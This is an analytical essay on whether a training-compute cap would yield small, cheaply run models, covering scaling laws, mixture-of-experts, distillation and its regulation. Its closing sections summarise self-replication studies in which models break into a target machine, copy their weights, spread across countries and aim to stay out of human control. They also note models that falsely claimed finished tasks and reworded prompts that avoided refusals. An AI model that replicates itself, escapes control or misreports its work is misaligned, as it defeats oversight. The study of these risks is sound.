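| 8 billion | 21 trillion | 2,600 | 4 GB | 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP |

Making the model about three times smaller or larger than the optimum has the same effect on its loss as giving up a third to two fifths of the compute. That is a modest sacrifice for a developer with a good reason to prefer another size. But going down to 8 billion parameters wastes about six sevenths of the compute, and the resulting model is only as good as a compute-optimal one with around 35 billion parameters.

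The penalty for extreme overtraining is probably even larger than this. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters to see whether small models stop improving as they are trained on more text. The models kept improving, up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest and up to 1,000 for the others. But the study also found that formulas fitted to ordinary training runs overestimate the benefit of extra text at extreme ratios, and Besiroglu and colleagues' formula was fitted to ordinary runs.

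A company with many users would have reason to prefer the 27-billion-parameter model. Processing 10 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP with the 91-billion-parameter model, nearly twice the compute used to train it, and 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP with the 27-billion-parameter model. The difference is more than the compute used for the training run. The smaller model also fits on a gaming graphics card. Under the strictest cap, ordinary commercial pressure could therefore produce the kind of model predicted in the case against caps.

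### Smaller models at the same quality need more compute

The same pressure exists without a cap, and it can produce better small models when training compute isn't limited. Overtraining normally means using more training compute to get the same quality from a smaller model. In another of Sardana and colleagues' examples, a model with 13.6 billion parameters matches a compute-optimal one with 30 billion by training on 2.84 times as much text. Multiplying the two changes gives 29% more training compute, which a developer already at the legal limit couldn't use.

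Besiroglu and colleagues' formula implies that the best dense model trained under a 10^24 FLOP cap would have 90 to 100 billion parameters. A 27-billion-parameter model could match it after training on about 19 trillion tokens, but this would take 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times the cap. Without a cap, a developer could pay for the longer run and release a model of that quality that runs on gaming cards. The cap would prevent anyone from lawfully training a dense model that small to the same quality, unless better methods or distillation made up the difference.

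A cap can therefore make the typical new model smaller while making models of a given quality larger. The case against caps depends on small models that are also capable enough to replicate. If a cap makes models smaller but also less capable, it may not increase the number of such models. Premise 2 is meant to fill this gap with distillation.

### Developers who want the most capable model

A cap would seem to give a company that mainly wants capability a reason to stop overtraining. Without a cap, the company can make up for a small model's weakness by training it for longer. With total compute fixed, each step below the compute-optimal size lowers quality, and the company can't offset the loss with more training. The cap might therefore lead a company that had been training 27-billion-parameter models, so that it could serve them cheaply, to train larger ones, closer to 91 billion parameters.

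Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, found a reason why it might stay small. They considered a developer with two fixed budgets, one for training and one for use. The budget for use can pay for one answer from a large model or several from a small one. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

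> 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Roberts and colleagues set the second budget at about the compute needed for one pass through the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which is enough for ten passes through a 7-billion-parameter model. They fitted formulas to 106 models and found that the best model was much smaller and more heavily trained than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule recommends. They also trained some models in this range, which outperformed the compute-optimal ones at the same budgets.

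The study's setting resembles a training cap, since the training budget is fixed and the developer looks for the best results within it. But all the models had fewer than a billion parameters, the tasks were simple, and the result for 10^25 FLOP is an extrapolation. The study also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, even if nobody knows which one. That measure suits programming tasks with automatic tests, where software can discard the failures, much better than negotiations or payments, where a failed attempt may have consequences.

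So a cap could push model size in either direction, even for developers who care only about results. They would do better with a small model and many attempts when software can check the work, and with a model closer to the compute-optimal size when the work has to succeed the first time.

### Mixture-of-experts models under a cap

The calculations so far assume dense models. A cap measured in FLOP does not limit the idle weights of a mixture-of-experts model. A developer can double the number of experts without increasing the operations per token, apart from the small amount needed to choose among them.

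Abnar and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models at several fixed compute budgets, varying their sparsity, which they defined as the share of experts that stay idle for each token. At every budget, loss fell as sparsity rose. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense models but fewer active parameters. The extra experts added capacity, and using fewer active parameters left enough compute to train on more tokens.

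*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026), a larger study from Amazon, found the same trend in models with up to 79 billion total parameters. It measured sparsity as the share of all parameters that stay idle. When the budget counted only FLOP, the best sparsity was always the highest in the data, about 98%. The study doesn't claim that the trend continues to 100%.

Hardware limits sparsity in practice. The experts fill the memory of many chips. These chips have to send tokens to whichever chip holds the right expert and back, and they spend part of their time waiting. On a simulated cluster of 512 chips, Sarkar and colleagues found that their sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per useful operation as their least sparse one. When they fixed the number of chips and days, the best design was less sparse than the best one based on FLOP count alone.

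A developer under a legal cap would face the first kind of limit more than the second, because the cap would apply to operations and the developer could still have plenty of chips and time. At the rate implied by Scher and colleagues' figures, 512 H100s would need about three weeks to perform 10^24 FLOP. If the same slowdown applied, the run would take a little over five weeks. A large company would probably accept the longer run for a better model, but a small laboratory with a few rented chips might not.

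Higher sparsity has other drawbacks. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models did worse at reading comprehension than denser models with the same loss, possibly because they do less computation per token. Letting the models reason step by step reduced the disadvantage. Adding experts also stops helping if the model becomes too large to train on enough text within the budget. And when a model's total size is fixed and small for its training budget, the best sparsity is well below the maximum, so a developer designing for a machine with limited memory would choose a denser model.

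Even with these limits, a FLOP cap gives developers a reason to add weights, which increases the memory a copy needs, but the smaller active part of the model makes the copy faster. A capped but well-equipped developer might therefore typically produce a model that needs a lot of memory but little computation per token.

### Two real models on the wrong sides of the cap

DeepSeek-V3, the model from which its developer built DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives

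> 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which agrees reasonably well with the 4 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues cite for R1, since R1 includes further training. The run would have broken a cap of 10^24 but none of the others.

To stay under the strictest cap, DeepSeek could have kept the design and used less text. A budget of 10^24 FLOP pays for

> 10^24 ÷ (6 × 37 billion) ≈ 4.5 trillion tokens

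This is under a third of the text the real model was trained on, so the capped version would be worse, though it would still have been trained on about 120 tokens per active parameter. It would be exactly as large as the original and need the same hardware. At 4 bits, its weights take up 336 GB, which requires a server with several datacenter chips or one of the few desktop computers with 512 GB of shared memory.

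OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, by contrast, is a small model trained with a lot of compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that training it took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the strictest cap and more than either DeepSeek model. It has 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active, and OpenAI published it at slightly more than 4 bits per weight. The weights take up roughly 60 GB, so the model runs on a single datacenter chip with 80 GB of memory.

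| | DeepSeek-V3's design, cut to 4.5 trillion tokens | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^24 FLOP | about 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Allowed under a 10^24 cap | yes | no |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 117 billion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 5.1 billion |
| Weights at about 4 bits | 336 GB | roughly 60 GB |
| Hardware for one copy | server | one datacenter chip |

The estimate of 5 × 10^24 FLOP for gpt-oss-120b looks high. By the formula, that much compute would train 5.1 billion active parameters on about 160 trillion tokens, eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. OpenAI may have spent much of the compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. In that case, Scher and colleagues' separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would also have blocked the model. Or the estimate may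 be too high. With 30 trillion tokens, the same design would need 9.2 × 10^23 FLOP and fit under the strictest cap.

Whichever explanation is right, training compute is a poor guide to the hardware a copy needs. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow a new model that needs a whole server and could forbid one that fits on a single chip.

### Which caps and motives lead to smaller models

Premise 1 is very weak if the cap is 10^27 FLOP. The cap would affect only developers planning larger training runs, and a compute-optimal dense model trained at the cap would still need more than one large server to run. A developer could train a much smaller model, but would do so for reasons unrelated to the cap.

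A cap of 10^25 FLOP would change more, though mostly among large models. DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b would both remain legal. A company planning a 10^26 FLOP run would have to cut its compute tenfold. If it built compute-optimal dense models, their size would fall from about 910 billion parameters to 290 billion. The smaller model would run on two workstation cards instead of most of a server, which would make copies cheaper but still not suitable for home computers. To fit a gaming card, the company would have to choose a model about a tenth of the optimal size, and its main reason to do that, cheaper service, exists without a cap.

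The strictest cap, 10^24, is where premise 1 has its best chance, and developers' motives decide the outcome:

- A company that sells access to a dense model at a low price would probably overtrain one with 20 to 40 billion parameters. One copy would fit on a gaming card.
- A company that wants many attempts at tasks that software can check might choose a similar size or a smaller one, if Roberts and colleagues' results carry over to large models.
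- A company that wants the best possible dense model for work that has to succeed the first time would build one with roughly 90 billion parameters, which needs a workstation card or two gaming cards.
- A company with plenty of chips that wants the lowest loss would build a mixture-of-experts model with hundreds of billions of parameters. One copy would need a server.

The large AI companies seem closest to the last case. They already own far more hardware than a 10^24 FLOP training run could use, and a cap on training would free more of it for inference. Memory would limit them less than the legal cap on training compute. They also compete on price, but a mixture-of-experts model can keep computation per token low without reducing total size. A cap therefore gives them less reason to release a compact dense model than the simple square-root calculation suggests.

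However, most developers release families of models rather than a single size, and the smaller members are already overtrained, as Roberts and colleagues point out. A cap's effect on replication therefore depends on what it does to the best model that fits on cheap hardware. Under the strictest cap, 10^24 FLOP, a developer could train a new 8-billion-parameter model on up to 21 trillion tokens, more than Meta used for Llama 3. A dense 27-billion-parameter model could be trained on only 6.2 trillion. The cap would restrict models of that size, and developers would need a stronger teacher or better training methods to keep improving them.

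## Distillation under a cap

Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a 27-billion-parameter model would need about three times the legal compute to match the best dense model that the cap allows. According to Premise 2, distillation can make up the difference, because the small model (the student) can learn more from each token with a teacher's help than from ordinary training.

### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

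Suppose a training text reads "The soup was too hot." Ordinary training raises the model's probability for "hot" after "too" and lowers it for the other words, including "salty", which would have fit just as well. These accidents of word choice average out, but only over a lot of text, on the scale of trillions of tokens.

One form of distillation uses the teacher's whole forecast instead of the author's word. The developer runs the same text through the teacher, which might give "hot" a probability of 50%, "salty" 30% and "cold" 15%, with the other 5% spread over the rest of the vocabulary. The training program then shifts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to these. At each token, it tries to make this sum as small as possible:

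> distillation loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, so each position in the text carries information about many possible next tokens instead of one. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) mentions several possible reasons this helps, such as a less noisy training signal, and notes that researchers haven't agreed on one.

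This method usually requires the teacher's weights, because chat services don't provide full probabilities. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, storing the teacher's predictions for a trillion tokens would take 200,000 terabytes. Developers therefore run the teacher alongside the student during training, or store only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position.

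The other form needs only the text the teacher produces. The developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, usually with its reasoning written out, and discards the answers that fail a check. The student then trains on the rest as it would on any other text. The developer can do this through an ordinary paid account. The method suits multi-step skills because the text shows how the teacher broke a problem down and corrected its mistakes.

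### When a teacher is worth its compute

Busbridge and colleagues wanted a formula that predicts how good a student will be, like the one Hoffmann and colleagues found for ordinary training. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, using the first form of distillation. In one set of experiments, they used each of six compute-optimal teachers to train students of many sizes at fixed compute budgets. In another, they varied the teachers and kept the students the same.

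The teacher's size and the amount of text it had trained on affected the student only through the teacher's own loss. As the teacher's loss fell, a given student first improved and then got worse, because the teacher's predictions became too hard for it to imitate. Researchers call this the capacity gap. A very small student may therefore learn less from the strongest available model than from a weaker one.

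Whether distillation beats ordinary training depends on whose compute the comparison includes. Busbridge and colleagues divide the total into three parts, which in simplified form are:

> total FLOP ≈ 6 × student parameters × student tokens (training the student)
>
> + 2 × teacher parameters × student tokens (running the teacher)
>
> + 6 × teacher parameters × teacher tokens (training the teacher)

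If the teacher already exists, or will be used for many students or other purposes, distillation produces a better student than ordinary training with the same compute. This advantage holds up to an amount of compute that rises with the student's size. Beyond that, ordinary training catches up, because with enough text a model can learn everything its size allows without a teacher. If the teacher is trained for only one student and its training compute is counted, ordinary training always produces the better model.

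Applying this to a cap takes some extrapolation, because training the study's largest model on its largest amount of text would have taken about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the strictest cap. A 27-billion-parameter student has a better chance of staying below the limit than an 8-billion-parameter one trained on 21 trillion tokens, but these experiments don't show where the limit lies at 10^24 FLOP. The study also measured how well models predict web text, which is only loosely related to how well they work as agents.

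### Three rules for the teacher's compute

A cap could count the teacher's compute, ignore it, or forbid using any teacher trained above the cap. The table shows how much text a 27-billion-parameter student could train on within 10^24 FLOP, depending on which compute counts toward the cap.

| What counts toward the cap | Teacher in the example | Text for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no teacher | none | 6.2 trillion tokens |
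| Training the teacher, running it and training the student | new model with 65 billion parameters | 1.7 trillion tokens |
| Running the teacher and training the student | DeepSeek-V3 | 4.2 trillion tokens |
| Training the student only | any | 6.2 trillion tokens |

In the second row, the developer spends half the cap on a compute-optimal teacher and the other half on the student. Busbridge and colleagues' result implies that this student would be worse than one trained in the ordinary way on 6.2 trillion tokens. Normally a developer could get around this by using the same teacher for many students, which spreads the teacher's compute across them. But a cap applies to each model separately, so a law that counted the teacher's full compute toward every student's total would remove that advantage. Under such a law, a student of DeepSeek-V3 would be over the cap before its own training began,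 and Premise 2 would fail.

A milder version would count only the operations used to run the teacher. Running DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, takes less than half as many operations per token as training the student. The student would train on about a third less text, but the better training signal from the teacher might well more than make up for that.

A cap that ignored the teacher's compute would be easy to get around. A developer could train a 91-billion-parameter teacher with 10^24 FLOP and then spend another 10^24 FLOP on a 27-billion-parameter student. Both runs would be legal, though the student would have benefited from twice the permitted compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) uses data from a 2023 experiment in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. If that saving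 carried over to this scale, the student would need about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to match the best dense model under the cap, instead of 3.1 × 10^24, so distillation would close nearly all of the gap.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators assume a saving of up to tenfold. That figure is weaker, because they infer it partly from students that were up to ten times smaller than their teachers. A smaller student counts as a saving only if it is as capable as its teacher, and many of those students weren't. Pistillo and Villalobos also warn that the experiments behind such estimates were not designed to measure savings.

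If teachers above the cap were forbidden, developers could still train new 91-billion-parameter teachers. Because of the capacity gap, a small student learning to predict ordinary text might lose little from the ban. It would lose more when the teacher has to solve hard problems and write out the solutions, because the teacher can only demonstrate solutions it can find.

That ban would be hard to enforce. Text doesn't reliably show which model wrote it, and people have already published large collections of answers from strong models. A legal teacher model might also have learned from an illegal one, in which case inspectors would have to trace a chain of models and datasets.

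### Models that predate the cap

The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would leave existing models above 10^24 FLOP in use, at least those with public weights. By the time any real agreement took effect, there would be more such models than in 2025, including stronger ones. They could serve both as teachers and as starting points for new versions.

The limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would restrict such new versions. A developer could train an existing 27-billion-parameter model on about 620 billion more tokens, or an 8-billion-parameter model on 2.1 trillion. The limit is meant to prevent large modifications, and it would rule out another full round of training on trillions of tokens for a 27-billion-parameter model. But it would easily allow distillation from written answers, which often needs far less text.

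The draft article that sets the training limits has no separate limit for training a new "student" model on the outputs of an older "teacher" model. Generating a dataset with the teacher changes no parameters, so under the draft's definition of a training run, the compute used would probably not count toward the student's total. The case is less clear when the teacher runs alongside the student, since a lawyer could describe the two as one process that optimizes the student. On the more natural reading of the definition, the draft comes close to the rule that ignores the teacher's compute.

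Inspectors could still restrict distillation in runs above 10^22 FLOP. Developers would have to show them all the training code and data before training, and could use only techniques on an approved list. The draft names data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, so the agreement's technical body could decline to approve training on a stronger model's outputs. A ban on research into much more efficient training methods could also stop people from improving distillation. But runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval, and just under 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a 27-billion-parameter model on about 62 billion tokens of text generated by a teacher model.

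Old teachers, however, stop getting better. Busbridge and colleagues saw some students overtake their teachers, but distillation mostly moves a student toward the teacher's level. Under a strict cap, small models could keep catching up with the large models trained in the last year before it, but further gains would have to come from other sources. A cap adopted in 2028 would leave much better teachers available than one adopted in 2025.

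### How existing laws count a teacher

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, includes synthetic data generation in this total. The compute a teacher uses to write training text would therefore seem to count, as in the third row of the table. The recital does not mention the compute used to train the teacher, and Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that the Act doesn't address distillation as such.

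American law offers less guidance. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations but did not deal with distillation. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A California bill, SB 1047, might have covered some models derived from others, but only if the original was above the threshold. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer who trains a large teacher model, never releases it, and sells only a distilled student that falls below the threshold. If the law imposes duties on developers of large models, this developer could avoid them as long as regulators never check for unreleased models. A cap would make the teacher itself illegal. Inspectors could then look for its training run, which would need many chips for a long time and would be much easier to find than evidence of distillation in a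 small student.

They propose two remedies. One would regulate every student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, whatever the student's own compute. Under a cap, this amounts to forbidding such teachers. The other would lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP would become 10^23 for them. If distillation saves 60% of training compute, a student trained with 10^23 FLOP would only match an ordinary model trained with 2.5 × 10^23. Developers would do better to train without a teacher and use the full 10^24, or to distill without disclosing it.

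### What students learned in 2025

Two results from early 2025 showed how little compute it can take to pass on a skill. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on just 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers made it reason for longer. Even at the chips' maximum speed, the training would have used only 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, one four-thousandth of Scher and colleagues' limit on post-training.

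DeepSeek did the same on a larger scale. It used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, to train six open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, against 79.8% for the far larger R1. Training the same 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and no teacher yielded only 47%. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and training went through them three times, distilling the 32-billion-parameter student took about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP. Scher and colleagues' agreement would allow such a run without approval.

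But both 32-billion-parameter students started from models that had already learned a great deal. Alibaba reported training the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens, which for a 32-billion-parameter model means about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The thousand examples seem to have taught the model to use what it already knew by reasoning at length before answering, since so few examples can't teach mathematics from scratch. Under the strictest cap, nobody could train a new starting model like these, but anyone could still use the existing ones.

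Smaller starting models would remain legal. The 7-billion-parameter student's starting model took somewhat less than 10^24 FLOP to train, and the student scored 55.5% on AIME 2024. But its teacher, R1, would have been illegal to train. The history is therefore much stronger evidence for premise 2 if developers can keep using models from before the cap than if they have to start again with teachers below it.

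### The disputes of 2026 over closed models

Developers of closed models don't publish their weights, and most forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has since reported campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. American security agencies published a joint warning on 8 September, and China called the accusations unfounded.

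Training on the 16 million exchanges would take little compute. If each contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, and a 27-billion-parameter student could train on all of them with about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. That is half the amount at which Scher and colleagues' monitoring begins. The scarce resource is access to a good teacher, which a training cap does not control.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the students' ability came from these exchanges. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. The accusers also have a commercial interest. Better evidence that the practice is common comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents, which Khaleej Times published in November as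 *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The documents describe companies that build software to automate distillation and employ specialists to prepare the material. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because an American model has to answer a difficult question only once for a team to train on the answer many times.

Blocking accounts stops only some distillation. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that developers also buy logs of other people's conversations with the models. Those conversations come from legitimate accounts. Developers can also distill from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware relays a claim in the South China Morning Post that Thinking Machines, an American company, used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training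 data for its model Inkling.

American law gives the owners of closed models limited protection, as Tiwari (2026) explains in *Learning or Extraction?*. Copyright doesn't protect text that a machine wrote. A contract binds the customer who accepted it, but not someone who buys the outputs from that customer. Trade secret law might help, because a court has held that using a bot to scrape 43 million insurance quotes from a public website was improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. It is an open question whether that reasoning extends to a customer who stays within a provider's permitted limits. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports on a proposal in Congress, but guidance would not prohibit distillation.

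So a government that wanted to weaken premise 2 would have to regulate access to teacher models as well as training. For example, it could require providers to identify customers who collect outputs in bulk. This would not affect teachers whose weights are already public, which are also the ones that can supply full output probabilities.

### Narrow skills and general ability

An old objection to distillation is that student models pick up their teachers' style much more than their knowledge. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found this in small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models' answers to be competitive with ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well.

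Style can't explain the gains of the 2025 reasoning models, because competition problems have right answers and style doesn't help to find them. But the gains were uneven. In the s1 experiment, the same training that nearly doubled the mathematics score raised the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, only from 49% to 57%. Khaleej Times reports that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities but can preserve selected skills in smaller systems. A student model's best scores are therefore a poor guide to what it can do outside the material it trained on.

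The objection is weaker than it looks for replication. A copy needs a fairly narrow set of skills to rent a server, install software and recover from errors, and companies want most of these skills in coding agents. Developers therefore have good reason to include examples of such work in the training data for student models. There is also evidence that skill in acting transfers. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a 2018 experiment in which an agent with several specialised teachers matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps, then surpassed it.

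Distillation is least likely to pass on the ability to handle situations that no teacher demonstrated, such as a payment provider asking for identification or a host shutting the machine down. Anthropic also argues that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and a student trained only on helpful answers has seen no examples of refusal. A distilled model could therefore be more likely than its teacher to try to copy itself but worse at doing so, which makes tests on replication tasks a better guide to premise 3 than mathematics scores.

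## How small a model can be and still replicate

Premise 3 is that a model small enough to run on cheap hardware can replicate by itself. Copying files to a prepared machine takes little skill, but surviving for months takes much more, because bills come due and owners reclaim their computers. Published tests of small models stop well short of testing that kind of survival.

### The four abilities in RepliBench

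The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published a benchmark for replication in 2025. AISI's *RepliBench* divides the task into four abilities:

- Obtaining weights: getting the model's own weights out of the place where its developer keeps them.
- Replicating onto compute: installing the model and its agent program on a new machine and starting them.
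- Obtaining resources: acquiring the money or computers that new copies need.
- Persistence: keeping access to those computers and staying out of human control for long periods.

The benchmark has 20 families of tasks, such as opening an account with a cloud provider or deploying a copy that can deploy another. AISI reports 65 individual tasks in one place and 86 in another. The benchmark simulates many outside services, including payment processors. An agent attempts each task separately, so a failure at one stage doesn't stop it from trying the next.

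This design gives stronger evidence that a model can't replicate than that it can. A model that fails at some of the components probably can't replicate, but one that passes every test might still fail to carry out the whole sequence.

AISI tested seven leading models. The best one had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when given the hardest versions of the tasks. This standard is lenient, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of independent attempts meets it. A model can realistically try ten times to install software, but a bank may block an applicant after one bad forgery.

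The models were good at using cloud providers' websites and making cryptocurrency payments, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. Every model failed the identity check that financial services require. They also struggled to copy weights out past realistic security and to set up copies that would keep running. Some failures may not show a lack of ability, since models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, or recognized that they were in a simulation and refused to continue.

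Scores have risen quickly since 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares models on 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models available by summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still thought them unlikely to replicate under real-world conditions, where a system would have to complete several actions in sequence undetected. They remained weakest at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate, or that it would try unprompted.

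### Which abilities need a strong model

These scores don't show how performance depends on a model's size, but the four abilities seem to make quite different demands.

A model needs almost no skill to obtain its own weights if they are public, because it can download them. If they are secret, it has to get past its developer's security, which probably takes a strong model. A smaller model's weights are quicker to copy out, but the model is less skilled at getting past the same security.

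Installing a model on a new machine is ordinary technical work that companies want coding agents to do, and small models have done it in several experiments. Getting the machine is harder. Renting one takes money and often proof of identity, although AISI expected better image generators to make its identity check much easier to pass. Breaking into one requires neither, but it takes hacking skill.

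Persistence looks like the most demanding ability, because it includes reacting to events that nobody can list in advance. It is also the ability researchers have tested least in small models. The tests of small open models described below all ran for a few hours at most.

### Copying to a prepared machine

Two studies from Fudan University in Shanghai provide much of the early evidence that open models can copy themselves. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) told two models to create a running copy of themselves on the machine they were already using. The machine had eight datacenter chips, and each agent started in a folder containing its own weights and program. A trial counted as a success if a separate copy was running at the end.

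Qwen2.5-72B replicated itself in nine of ten trials and Llama-3.1-70B in five of ten. Llama failed to find a way to replicate in three trials. Its mistakes included starting a dummy program instead of the language model the copy needed. In one failed trial, an agent suspected a software conflict and shut down its own model. The researchers had earlier seen a 4-bit model copy itself between two computers with mid-range graphics cards, but give no success rate for that set-up.

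In the larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues gave 32 models ten trials each. This time the copy had to run in a separate container (a walled-off environment that behaves like another computer) with one 80 GB datacenter chip. The researchers supplied the container, its passkey and the scripts that start the model, but they left some necessary software off the list of requirements, so the agent had to notice what was missing. Eleven models succeeded at least once. Qwen2.5-32B and the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large each succeeded in seven trials.

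The study's best-known claim, that a model with 14 billion parameters can replicate, is accurate for the set-up, but the success rate is unclear. The results section gives 30% for Qwen2.5-14B, while the introduction gives 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters. The figures may be for different models, since the study also included Microsoft's Phi-4, which is almost the same size. Even the 30% figure, three successes in ten trials, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. Pan and colleagues point out that such a model can run on a personal computer, but their trials ran on datacenter chips.

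They report that none of the 15 smaller models, which had between 1 and 12 billion parameters, succeeded. Success was related to general ability as well as size. Only models that scored above 39 on LiveBench, a broad test of language models, succeeded. All the models dated from 2024 or January 2025, and newer models have since reached the same scores with fewer parameters. A newer model with 8 billion parameters might therefore pass the same test, so these results don't establish 14 billion as a permanent minimum.

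### Breaking into the target first

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, removed one advantage that the Fudan experiments had given the models. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the agent had to break into the target machine before copying itself there. The agent still had a lot of help. The prompt named the target and told the agent what to do. The target had one deliberate, simple weakness and no defences, stored login details that an intruder could find, and had enough graphics memory for the model.

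| Study | Model | Successful trials | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, December 2024 | Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 10 | same machine |
| | Qwen2.5-72B | 9 of 10 | same machine |
| Pan and colleagues, March 2025 | Qwen2.5-14B | 3 of 10 | passkey supplied |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 7 of 10 | passkey supplied |
| | Mistral Large, 123B | 7 of 10 | passkey supplied |
| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | agent had to break in |
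| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 of 25 | agent had to break in |
| | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 of 31 | agent had to break in |
| | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 | agent had to break in |

The 2026 figures exclude trials in which the model refused the task. The largest Qwen model refused 77 of 124 times, but a change of wording could often prevent refusals.

The 27-billion-parameter model did better than one with more than four times as many parameters. The gap could be due to chance or to the different agent programs the two models ran with. The larger model is also a mixture of experts with only 10 billion active parameters. Still, the result is no evidence that replication at this level needs more than 27 billion parameters.

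In its 48 attempts, the 27-billion-parameter model gained full control of the target 28 times, copied its weights there 27 times and ended with a working copy 16 times. Air and colleagues attribute the late failures mostly to transfers that took too long and sessions that exceeded the amount of text the model could handle, rather than to a lack of capability. For an unsupervised copy, such failures would be just as serious as a lack of capability.

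The copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt, and it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, one after another. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped the experiment. In repeated trials with the 122-billion-parameter model, copies made a second-generation copy in only 10 of 114 trials and a third-generation one in only 6 of 94.

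Air and colleagues also describe Qwen3.6-27B as running on consumer-grade hardware, but they tested it on an 80 GB datacenter card. A gaming card can hold only a compressed version. Jang and colleagues' tests suggest that this particular model makes few more tool errors when compressed to 4 bits, so the compressed version might well succeed too, though perhaps less often.

Stronger models are much better at the task. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working copy in 29 of 36 trials, compared with 2 of 36 for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Neither could copy its own weights, which Anthropic keeps secret, so both installed the largest Qwen model tested instead. Their success is therefore some evidence of what small models may be able to do later, but not of how easily a Claude model could escape.

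### Other tests from 2026

Anthropic's experiments suggest that small models still have difficulty completing the full replication sequence. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that the company tested whether models could find vulnerable household devices, copy themselves there and continue to spread. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, a much larger Chinese model, completed it, as did stronger models, in simplified tests with some security steps removed.

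In October, Anthropic predicted that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that small replicators carrying their own weights would follow soon after. The later date is the relevant one for the argument about caps, which concerns copies that carry their own weights. A smart oven, for example, may be easy to break into and could run a light agent program that calls a model elsewhere, but its memory is far too small for a 27-billion-parameter model.

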